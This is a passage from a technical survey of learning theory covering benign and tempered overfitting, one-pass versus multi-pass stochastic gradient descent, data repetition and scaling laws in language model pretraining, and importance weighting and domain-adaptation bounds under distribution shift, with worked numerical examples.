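In one of Shamir's examples, the large coordinate $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, the label is $e^{x_1}$, and the length of $t$ varies so that $\|t\|^2$ is about equal to the label. The model has no intercept. For $a = 1$, the best linear coefficient is about 1.10, with a population risk of 1.41. But the weighted loss divides each squared error by $e^{x_1}$. The label times its weight is then always 1, which is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so the minimum-norm coefficient converges to 0. The risk converges to 1.81, the same as a model that always predicts 0. The variances of these inputs are a textbook case for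 benign overfitting, and the inputs would have allowed it if the target were linear.

Changing the loss can have the same effect even when the linear model is correct. A model that fits every label exactly has zero training loss under squared loss, absolute loss and every other loss that is zero only for a perfect prediction, so the minimum-norm solution is the same for all of them. Suppose the label is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the input, and the one large coordinate is always 1. On fresh inputs, the interpolating solution predicts about 1, the mean, which is the best prediction for squared loss. For absolute loss, the best prediction is the median, 0, which has an expected loss of 1.0, while a prediction of 1 has an expected loss of 1.8.

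Shamir concludes that benign overfitting on one problem rules it out on others, because the same solution minimizes several empirical risks whose population versions have different minimizers. A training loss of zero is therefore not enough to tell which loss the designer chose or which population risk is low. In Shamir's setting, which population risk is low depends on the norm and the lengths of the small coordinates.

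Overfitting is more often benign in classification, because only the sign of the prediction matters. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges in direction to the *maximum-margin* classifier, which separates the training examples by the widest possible gap. Shamir shows that this classifier's large coordinates minimize a different weighted loss, which still favors predictions with the right sign. If a linear rule separates the classes before label noise is added, overfitting is benign for almost any distribution of the large coordinates, at least up to some positive level of noise.

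### Other norms and combined inputs

Most of this theory concerns the Euclidean norm because plain gradient descent favors solutions that are small in that norm. Developers now often use other optimizers, such as Adam, which in some settings finds the interpolating solution with the smallest possible largest weight (the minimum-$\ell_\infty$-norm solution). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, September 2026) extended the theory to a wide range of norms without assuming normally distributed inputs.

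For $m$ small directions of variance $v$ and a few large ones that contain the signal, their sufficient conditions, leaving out logarithmic factors, are

$$mv \ll n \ll m \ \text{ for the Euclidean norm}, \qquad m^2v \ll n \ll m \ \text{ for the } \ell_\infty \text{ norm}.$$

The earlier example, with $m = 10{,}000$, $v = 0.0001$ and $n = 100$, easily meets the Euclidean condition, because $mv = 1$, but fails the $\ell_\infty$ condition, because $m^2v = 10{,}000$. If the true coefficient and the noise variance are both 1, their approximation gives the large direction a coefficient of only about 0.16 in the minimum-$\ell_\infty$-norm solution. The excess risk is then about 0.7, compared with 0.02 for the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution. The $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the largest weight, so thousands of moderate weights on the small directions give no larger a norm than one such weight,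 and together they fit most of the signal in the sample. Two optimizers could therefore both reach zero training loss on the same data, and one would overfit benignly while the other lost most of the signal. If the small directions had a variance of only $10^{-8}$, both conditions would hold.

The $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, behaves worse. Earlier work had proved that minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolation can be benign for normally distributed inputs. Barzilai and Shamir keep the same covariance but let each coordinate take only two values, a positive and a negative one, with equal probability. With suitable noise, the excess risk is then at least $\sigma^2\ln(n)/9$ with probability at least 1/5, so it grows without limit as $n$ increases. This happens because, with enough coordinates, every pattern of signs over the $n$ examples appears in some coordinate. The solution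 then keeps the largest error left by the signal coordinate small, rather than the average squared error, so a few extreme labels can determine it. The construction needs more than $2n2^n$ dimensions, which is far from practice, but it proves that covariance alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign for the $\ell_1$ norm, whereas it nearly does for the Euclidean norm. The positive results still require a linear target and independent coordinates.

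Combining inputs raises a different difficulty, for example when a hospital adds a second scanner and trains a model on both sets of measurements. In *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (October 2026), Liu and Xia ask whether benign overfitting on each input separately implies benign overfitting on the two together. They assume normally distributed inputs, which may depend on each other, and keep the quantity to be predicted the same throughout.

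For regression, they give a condition on the variances that guarantees benign overfitting. If both inputs satisfy it, so does every combination of them, however the two are correlated. Overfitting on a particular task can also be benign when the condition isn't met, but then it isn't guaranteed to stay benign when the inputs are combined. As an invented example, let the first input be the one from the earlier example, with an implicit penalty of 1, and let the second consist of a million independent directions of variance 0.01, all unrelated to the label. A model trained on the second input alone can do no better than predict 0, and the minimum-norm solution predicts close to 0 because it spreads the noise over a million directions. When the model is trained on both inputs, however, the implicit penalty is 10,001, and the model loses 99% of the signal it would have learned from the first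 input alone.

Liu and Xia find that every pattern is possible in classification. Two inputs that are benign separately can be harmful together, and two that are harmful separately can be benign together. They also construct two inputs that are each benign for both tasks but whose combination is benign only for classification.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

In most of these theorems, the number of dimensions grows with the sample size. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) instead fix the distribution and let only the sample size grow, as when a developer collects more data for the same task. They sort learning methods by the limit of the expected population risk.

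| | Limit of the squared error | Limit of the error rate with $K$ balanced classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | The lowest possible | Kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Higher, but below $1 - 1/K$ | One-nearest-neighbor rule |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | $1 - 1/K$, as for random guessing | Linear regression at the double descent peak |

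The classification also covers methods that do not interpolate, such as ridge regression. Interpolating methods can be benign even in a fixed dimension. One such method averages the training labels, giving each a weight that grows without limit as a new input approaches the corresponding training input. The resulting function follows the true curve except for a narrow spike at each training point, much like Mücke and Steinwart's good minimizer.

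The one-nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, shows what tempered overfitting is like. Suppose there are two classes, the true class is a fixed function of the input, and a random 10% of all labels are flipped. The best possible rule predicts the true class and disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels. With a very large sample, the nearest neighbor almost always has the same true class as the fresh input. The rule is then wrong when exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens with probability

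$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

More data cannot reduce this error below 18%. The rule gets the true class wrong 10% of the time, while the best rule never does. Taking a majority vote of the three nearest neighbors lowers the error on noisy labels to about 12%, and letting the number of neighbors grow slowly with the sample size makes the method benign. But a vote can overrule a training example's own label, so these rules no longer interpolate.

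Mallinar and colleagues find benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting in *kernel regression*, which is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of functions of the input. Without a ridge penalty, if the variances of these functions fall as $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the squared error on fresh noisy labels converges to $\alpha\sigma^2$. For $\alpha = 1.1$, that is 10% above the best possible. Variances that fall faster than any such power lead to catastrophic overfitting, while the very slow decay that Bartlett and colleagues identified leads to benign overfitting. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations with exact power laws agreed with it. For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, the predicted excess risk shrinks in proportion to $1/d$ as the input dimension $d$ grows, so tempered overfitting can be nearly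 harmless when $d$ is large.

### What trained networks do

Mallinar and colleagues then flipped different shares of the training labels and trained neural networks until they fitted every label. One was a large image classifier that separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. More flipped labels led to more test errors. As the sample grew, the error settled well above the best possible level and well below random guessing. The same happened with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with digits, and with a simple network on artificial data whose true label was always 1. In these classification experiments, the error on correctly labeled test data approached a straight line, with each additional percentage point of flipped labels adding about one point of error. The nearest-neighbor rule has the same slope.

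These networks were therefore tempered. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, and it shows that larger samples did not remove the extra error. It also changes what the theory has to explain. Bartlett and colleagues set out to explain why networks seem to predict well after fitting noisy data perfectly, but predicting well need not mean predicting nearly as well as possible. The experiments used moderately sized datasets, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

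The theorems do not contradict these results, because they rarely cover such networks. They come closest with very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models with a huge number of features when trained from suitable starting points. Bartlett and colleagues note that the variances of these features can shrink slowly enough for their theorem, but that the features are not independent in the way it requires. They also call the setting somewhat unrealistic. Later proofs treat networks directly, but according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all of them require inputs with significantly more dimensions than there are examples. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting that condition, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. *Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the risk of networks when an adversary has altered a fixed share of the training labels. As the sample grows, the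 bound levels off at a value proportional to that share, which is consistent with tempered overfitting.

Stopping training early changed the outcome. On a task with two kinds of digits, networks stopped at the best point in training approached zero error on correctly labeled test images as the training set grew, even when many training labels were flipped. On another digit task, a small network's overfitting was nearly benign after one epoch but tempered once the network had fitted every label.

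Mallinar and colleagues tracked the change within single runs by training a network on labels with mean 1 and variance 1 that were unrelated to the inputs. The best prediction is always 1, with an expected squared error of 1. At every sample size, training and test loss at first fell together, and the test loss came close to 1. The training loss could fall below 1 only if the network fitted noise, and once it did, the test loss began to rise. The test loss kept rising for the rest of the run and ended at a finite value above 1, and larger samples did not bring it back down to 1.

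## One pass and many passes: from stochastic approximation to language models

In Mallinar and colleagues' last experiment, training loss and test loss fell together until the network began to fit noise. One reason the two can fall together early on is that the examples are still new to the model. If a run of SGD uses each example only once, no example has influenced the parameters before its own step, so each is as informative about the population as a held-out example. Statisticians studied such procedures before Vapnik and Chervonenkis began their work on ERM, starting from a problem with no fixed sample.

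### Finding a root from noisy measurements

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experiment whose average response $M(x)$ depends on a level $x$ in an unknown way. The experimenter wants the level $\theta$ at which the average response equals a target $\alpha$, but can only try one level after another and record a noisy response $y_n$ each time. Their rule for choosing the next level is

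$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n).$$

One of their applications is a test in which each subject either responds to a dose ($y = 1$) or does not ($y = 0$). Suppose the experimenter wants to find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, and starts at 10 with step sizes $a_n = 1/n$. If the first subject responds, the second dose is $10 + (0.5 - 1) = 9.5$. If the second subject doesn't respond, the third dose is $9.5 + \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) = 9.75$.

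Robbins and Monro proved that $x_n$ converges to $\theta$ if the responses are bounded, $M$ never decreases and has a positive slope at $\theta$, and the steps shrink like $1/n$. Such steps add up to infinity, so the levels can reach $\theta$ from any starting point. The squares of the steps have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise has bounded variance.

The experimenter uses each response once and then discards it. The doses converge to the point where $M(x)$, the expected response over all possible subjects, equals $\alpha$, even though nobody ever computes $M(x)$. SGD with fresh examples follows the same rule, with $M$ as the gradient of the population risk, zero as the target, and the gradient of the loss on one example as the noisy measurement.

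### Fresh examples and repeated ones

Write $R_P(w)$ for the population risk of the model with parameters $w$. If $z_t$ is a new draw from $P$, independent of $w_t$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)\,\big|\,w_t\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(w_t, z)\big] = \nabla R_P(w_t).$$

The gradient on a fresh example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of population risk. Throughout the first pass, $z_t$ is independent of $w_t$, because $w_t$ depends only on earlier examples. This independence fails when an example returns, because the earlier step on that example helped determine $w_t$. If the program picks an example at random from a sample it has already used, the expected gradient is that of the empirical risk, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of population risk.

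An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee fast progress. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin worked out the speed for convex losses in a 1983 book, and Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, give the argument in a few lines. Let $w^*$ be the parameters with the lowest population risk, $D$ the largest possible distance from the starting point, $G$ a bound on the typical size of a gradient, and $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$. A step of length $\eta$ changes the squared distance to $w^*$ as follows:

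$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t - w^*) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Because $g_t$ is unbiased and the risk is convex, the expected value of $g_t\cdot(w_t - w^*)$ is at least the expected excess risk. On average, then, a step brings the parameters closer to $w^*$ unless the excess risk is already below $\eta G^2/2$. Adding up $n$ steps shows that the average of the parameters over the run has an expected excess risk of at most

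$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2} = \frac{DG}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt n}.$$

With $D = G = 1$ and 10,000 examples, both the step length and the bound are 0.01. Without further assumptions, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and its proof does not use the empirical risk. This explains how SGD can succeed on the convex problems where ERM fails.

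Steps of length $1/n$ can make convergence very slow. Nemirovski and colleagues give the example of minimizing $x^2/10$ from $x = 1$ without noise, where more than 1% of the initial distance to the minimum remains after a billion steps. Nemirovski and Yudin therefore used longer steps and averaged the iterates to reduce the noise.

In stochastic programming, minimizing the average over a fixed sample is called sample average approximation, and Nemirovski and colleagues treat it and stochastic approximation as competing methods. Machine learning textbooks often merge them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* traces SGD to Robbins and Monro but introduces it as a way to minimize empirical risk. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) defines SGD for the empirical risk, then adds that explaining its success requires a closer look at what it guarantees for the population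 risk.

### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

In simple cases both descriptions are correct. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, the loss on an example $z$ is $\tfrac12(w - z)^2$, and the sample is 2, 4, 9. The gradient is $w - z$, so each step moves $w$ part of the way towards the current example. Starting from 0 with steps of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, SGD gives

$$0 + 1\,(2 - 0) = 2, \qquad 2 + \tfrac12(4 - 2) = 3, \qquad 3 + \tfrac13(9 - 3) = 5.$$

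The result, 5, is the sample mean, which is exactly the empirical risk minimizer. We also reached it in three steps, each using an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. If the numbers come from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess risk after $n$ of them is $\sigma^2/(2n)$.

A second pass over the same numbers, with steps of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, moves $w$ to 4.25, 4.2 and back to 5. At $w = 5$ the gradients on the three examples are 3, 1 and −4, which average to zero whatever $\mu$ is. If $\mu$ is 6, the gradient of the population risk there is −1, so fresh examples would on average have increased $w$. With three new numbers, the run would have ended at the mean of six draws, and the expected excess risk would have fallen from $\sigma^2/6$ to $\sigma^2/12$, whereas the repeats leave it unchanged.

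### Benign underfitting

One pass of SGD can produce a low population risk without producing a low empirical risk. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2023) constructs convex problems where this happens. With the usual step length of about $1/\sqrt n$, one pass over $n$ examples reaches a population risk within a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible, but its empirical risk stays above the minimum by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

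In their construction, each example switches a huge number of coordinates on or off, and each coordinate is on with a small probability. The main part of the loss is the length of $w$ counting only the coordinates that are on. A fresh example has almost none of the relevant coordinates on, so every $w$ has a population risk near zero. But there are so many coordinates that at every point in the run, some have been on in all the examples so far. A second part of the loss records these coordinates in extra parameters and pushes SGD one step along one of them. Later examples almost certainly have that coordinate off, so no later gradient reverses the step.

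In a small version with four examples and steps of 1/2, SGD moves along coordinate $a$ at example 2, along $b$ at example 3 and along $c$ at example 4.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Loss of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | on | on | on | 0.87 |
| Example 2 | off | on | on | 0.71 |
| Example 3 | off | off | on | 0.50 |
| Example 4 | off | off | off | 0 |

The final model's empirical risk is about 0.52, and for large samples the same pattern gives about 2/3. The run started at the zero vector, which has an empirical risk of 0, so SGD has raised the empirical risk. The generalization gap is negative because the model does worse on its training examples than on new ones.

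This is the reverse of benign overfitting. Most generalization theory bounds the population risk by the empirical risk plus the size of the gap. Here both terms are constants, so no such bound can show that SGD succeeds, even though the argument from fresh gradients proves it in a few lines. Koren and colleagues conclude that neither uniform convergence, stability, nor an implicit preference for simple minimizers of the training loss can explain one-pass SGD in this setting. They also show that the discrepancy is one-sided, since for convex losses the population risk after one pass exceeds the empirical risk by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ in expectation.

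The result depends on the order in which the examples are used. Koren and colleagues also studied a version that makes $n$ random draws from the sample with replacement, so some examples are used several times and others never. With a suitable average of the parameters, the excess population risk is at most $10DG/\sqrt n$, and the empirical risk is also low. Some repetition is therefore compatible with the best rate, though about 63% of the steps in such a run use an example for the first time.

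### What a second pass can do

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked what happens if the run simply continues with a second pass over the whole sample. They proved that from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess population risk after $T$ steps of length $\eta$ is of order

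$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T,$$

up to a constant maximum. The first term is the cost of not having moved far enough and shrinks with more steps. The second grows with more steps and comes from fitting the particular sample. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt n$, the best choice for a single pass, the second term is already about 1.4 after two passes, however large the sample is.

Shorter steps reduce the damage. The table applies their formula to 10,000 examples, omitting constant factors. It also includes the term $\eta T/n$ from their upper bound, which matters only after many passes. The first row uses the classical one-pass bound.

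| Passes | Step length | Order of the worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

Even with the best step size for two passes, the guarantee is much worse than for one. Multi-pass training needs about as many passes as there are examples, all with tiny steps, to recover a guarantee of order $1/\sqrt n$.

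The construction builds on Feldman's problem, in which some directions have the lowest possible loss on every training example but a high loss on half of all fresh ones. During the first pass, the parameters stay close to their starting values but record which examples have come up. By the start of the second pass they encode the whole sample, which is enough to identify one of the bad directions. Another part of the loss then moves the parameters towards that direction, and no training example pushes them back. This cannot happen during the first pass, because a direction chosen then can depend only on past examples and would have a high loss on about half of those still to come.

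Drawing examples at random only delays the problem. After on the order of $n\log n$ steps, the run has probably used every example at least once, and the same bounds apply.

These worst-case theorems require convex losses with kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and at least several hundred times as many dimensions as examples. It is still unknown how multi-pass SGD behaves with smooth losses, and whether the same damage can occur where uniform convergence holds. The proof also guarantees only a small excess risk, about 1/24,000 with probability 1/2, for runs of at least 34 passes. This exceeds the one-pass bound only if the sample has billions of examples. The theorem shows that the one-pass guarantee doesn't extend to later passes, but it doesn't imply that a second pass will harm an ordinary model.

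### Language models trained for one epoch

For many years, neural networks needed repeated passes because their datasets were small. Early language models were also trained this way. Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) lists 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT model and 40 for Google's BERT, and argues that developers could collect more text from the web instead of repeating what they had.

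To test this, Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps, either for ten epochs on 45 million tokens or for one epoch on 450 million. The one-epoch run matched the best loss of the ten-epoch runs in 20,000 steps, a speedup of about 3.3 times. For an 18-million-parameter model, the speedup was 1.9 times. Dropout only slowed one-epoch training.

Komatsuzaki also notes that in one-epoch training, the average loss on recent batches is approximately the test loss, so a held-out set is less important. The program computes the loss on each batch before the model has trained on it, and the model changes little over a few batches. The reported training loss in such a run is therefore not the empirical risk of the final model. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the losses when each number is used are 2, 2 and 18, which average 7.3. The final model, $w = 5$, has losses of 4.5, 0.5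 and 8 on the same numbers, so its empirical risk is 4.3. Finding the empirical risk of a language model after one epoch would require running the finished model over the whole training set again.

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, concludes that one-epoch training optimizes the test loss itself. Bayesian methods, which average over many models consistent with the data, are also meant to optimize this loss, so Aitchison expects them to offer no advantage against overfitting in this setting. The argument doesn't apply when training repeats data.

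Aitchison claims that sufficiently short steps along unbiased gradients lead to a local optimum of the test loss, but a run over a finite text ends after a finite number of steps. Its result still depends on which examples were in the sample, just as the running mean ends at 5 when $\mu$ is 6. Training for one epoch removes the bias from reusing examples but leaves the error from having few of them.

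A single pass over a corpus may still contain repeats, because web text contains many copies and filters miss some of them. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much such copies harm a model. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that was 90% new. The other 10% came from a small pool of documents, which they repeated between a few times and thousands of times. They used a smaller pool when they repeated it more, so the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

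The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and for the smallest it was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. A tiny pool presumably takes little capacity to memorize, while a large pool repeated only a few times is nearly as useful as new text. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression with duplicated examples, so the peak is not specific to language models.

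At the peak, the loss on held-out text was 1 to 4% higher than without repeats. But loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up this small difference takes much more computation. At its worst, the largest model did no better than a model trained with 67% of the computation and no repeats. The 67% figure relies on a curve fitted to six training runs.

### When fresh text runs short

Computing power is now growing faster than the supply of good new text, so many developers are returning to repeated passes over the same data. They plan large training runs using *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to many small runs. These formulas predict the held-out loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens. The best known, the Chinchilla law of 2022, assumes that every token is new. A 2023 extension by Muennighoff and colleagues gives each further pass less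 weight, but under that formula a further pass can never raise the loss.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Both older formulas predicted too low a loss when there were many repeats. Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty for overfitting. With $U$ unique tokens and $r$ further passes after the first, the simplest version is

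$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+r)\big)^{b}} + c\,r\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The constant $L_0$ is the loss that no model can remove, and the next term is the loss added by having too few parameters. The third term counts repeated tokens as new, so it falls with every pass. The last term rises with every pass, and faster for a large model on a small corpus. For example, five passes over a billion tokens add a penalty of $4c$ for a model with a billion parameters, but only $0.4c$ for one with 100 million. In more detailed versions, the penalty grows more than proportionally with $r$ and with $N/U$.

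They tested each formula by training the model it predicts to be best for a fixed amount of computation and 500 million unique tokens. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Best model size | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Diminishing returns (2023) | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

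With the penalty included, it is better to spend the computation on a larger model and fewer passes.

Other researchers have tracked the validation loss through long runs. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, without weight decay. The training loss kept falling, but the validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping time fell from 21 epochs for a model with 11 million parameters to 6 epochs for one with 680 million. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla law recommends for that size.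 The validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of the run.

In these runs the second pass helped, and repetition became harmful only much later. This doesn't contradict Vansover-Hager and colleagues, because a neural network's loss is not convex and nobody designed the text to mislead the model. Early repeats probably help because one pass over a small corpus leaves the model far from fitting even the general patterns in it. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the optimization error is still large. Further passes reduce it, although their gradients are no longer unbiased for the population risk, and the validation loss rises only when the harm from fitting the particular sample outweighs this gain.

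### Delaying the minimum

The best number of epochs also depends on the training method. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty coefficient $c$ by about 70%. Under the simple formula, about three times as many repeats then produce the same penalty.

Batch size has a similar effect. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. The lowest validation loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences, after 8 epochs, and 2.977 with batches of 64, after 20 epochs. Late in training, the large-batch run had a lower training loss than the small-batch run but a higher validation loss. Min's explanation is that the noisier gradients of small batches probably act as regularization. However,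 reducing the batch size further, from 64 to 16, lowered the training loss but raised the validation loss.

Min then cut the documents into new sequences at every epoch, used the same weights for input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those weights. These changes lowered the best loss to 2.946 and moved it to epoch 32. For a model with 153 million parameters, the best epoch moved from 40 with large batches to 112 with smaller ones, and to 240 with all the changes. Training with small batches is slow because the steps must run one after another. Min extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion unique tokens would take more than 20 years.

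Chen and colleagues replaced a random 15% of the input tokens with other tokens while still training the model to predict the original ones. This lowered the minimum loss on new text from 4.015 to 3.841 and delayed it from epoch 16 to epoch 28. The best combination of changes reached a minimum of 3.805. It replaced fewer tokens, presented some sequences in reverse and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. These models trained on a modified task, yet they predicted the next token in new text better than a model trained only on ordinary next-token prediction.

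Yang and colleagues kept the training method the same and averaged several models. Four models with 85 million parameters, trained separately on the same 100 million tokens, together had a validation loss 0.16 lower than a single model with four times as many parameters. Ensembles also reached their minimum validation loss later. Yang and colleagues estimated from a fit that an ensemble of four should train for about 45% more epochs than a single model.

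They explain this with a simplified model and squared error. Let $s$ be the expected squared error of one member, and $c_{\text{sh}}$ the expected product of two members' errors on the same input, which measures the error they share. An ensemble of $m$ members has an expected error of

$$c_{\text{sh}} + \frac{s - c_{\text{sh}}}{m}.$$

If $s$ is 1.0 and $c_{\text{sh}}$ is 0.7, four members reduce the error to 0.775. In their model, only the part of the error that differs between members keeps growing late in training, so averaging makes longer training worthwhile. Adding more members cannot reduce the error below 0.7, because the shared part includes the error from training them all on the same sample.

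## Training on one distribution and deploying on another, 2000 to 2026

The held-out loss in these experiments measures risk on the training distribution $P$. More passes, smaller batches and ensembles can lower the population risk without changing the shift gap. To reduce the deployment risk, a designer has to use some knowledge of the deployment distribution $Q$ in training. Statisticians had a standard way of doing this by 2000, but it relies on the model being unable to fit every training example.

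### Weighting the training loss

Under *covariate shift*, $P$ and $Q$ differ only in how often each input occurs. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the two input densities. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying each training example's term by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, its *importance weight*. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the one-line justification. If $\bar\ell(x)$ is the model's expected loss at input $x$, which is the same under both distributions, then

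$$\mathbb E_P\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\right] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int \bar\ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = R_Q(f).$$

For a model fixed in advance, the weighted average over the training sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. The identity requires $p(x)$ to be positive wherever $q(x)$ is, because reweighting cannot account for inputs that never occur in training.

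Suppose a sample of 1,000 examples has 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and the two groups will be equally common in deployment. Each example's weight is its group's share in deployment divided by its share in the sample, which is $0.5/0.95 = 0.526$ for A and $0.5/0.05 = 10$ for B. A model fixed in advance makes 38 errors on A (4%) and 20 on B (40%). Its unweighted error rate is 5.8%. Its weighted error rate is $(38 \times 0.526 + 20 \times 10)/1{,}000 = 22\%$, which is the average of 4% and 40%.

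This correction makes the estimate less precise. With weights $v_i$, the *effective sample size* is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190.$$

If losses vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average over 190 examples from $Q$. Here the errors vary more in group B, so the estimate of 22% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 examples from $Q$.

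Outside such examples, nobody knows the weights. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) describe estimating them accurately as one of the key tasks. The naive approach is to estimate both densities and divide, but densities of high-dimensional inputs are hard to estimate, and a small error in $p(x)$ can produce a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues avoid this by estimating the ratio directly.

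Weighting changes the trained model only if the model class is too simple. Suppose the label is 0 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B, and the model must predict the same number for everyone. Minimizing unweighted squared loss gives a prediction of 0.05 and a deployment risk of 0.45, while minimizing weighted loss gives a prediction of 0.5 and a deployment risk of 0.25. But a model that can make a separate prediction for each group learns 0 for A and 1 for B with either loss. In the university slides *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) derives the general result for negative log-probability. If the class contains the true distribution of the label given the input, that distribution has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore under every distribution of inputs. Shimodaira had already shown that in this case not weighting works best for large samples, because weighting only adds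 variance.

### A bound with three terms

Importance weighting assumes that the relation between input and label stays fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped this assumption and asked how far the deployment risk of a classifier can exceed its population risk. For every classifier $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$, under zero–one loss,

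$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees under $P$ and how often it disagrees under $Q$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the minimum of $R_P(g) + R_Q(g)$ over all classifiers $g$ in the class.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. On $Q$, the error of $f$ is at most the error of $f^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on $P$ plus half the divergence. On $P$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_P(f) + R_P(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if $f$ has a population risk of 5%, half the divergence is 0.10, and the best joint classifier has errors of 2% and 4% on the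 two distributions, the deployment risk is at most 21%.

Unlike the importance weights, the divergence doesn't require densities. A designer can estimate it from unlabeled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. A low error means a large divergence. But the estimate needs many examples. For a class of VC dimension 100, at 95% confidence, Ben-David and colleagues' allowance for sampling error is about 1.8 with 10,000 unlabeled inputs from each distribution, which makes the bound useless. With a million from each, the allowance is about 0.22.

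Unlabeled data alone is not enough to estimate $\lambda$, however much there is. In the earlier ID-number example, the inputs did not change, so the divergence was zero, but the probability of label 1 fell from 0.7 to 0.4. The best joint rule always outputs 1. Its error is 0.3 on the training distribution and 0.6 on the deployment distribution, so $\lambda = 0.9$. The bound on its deployment error is $0.3 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.2$, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

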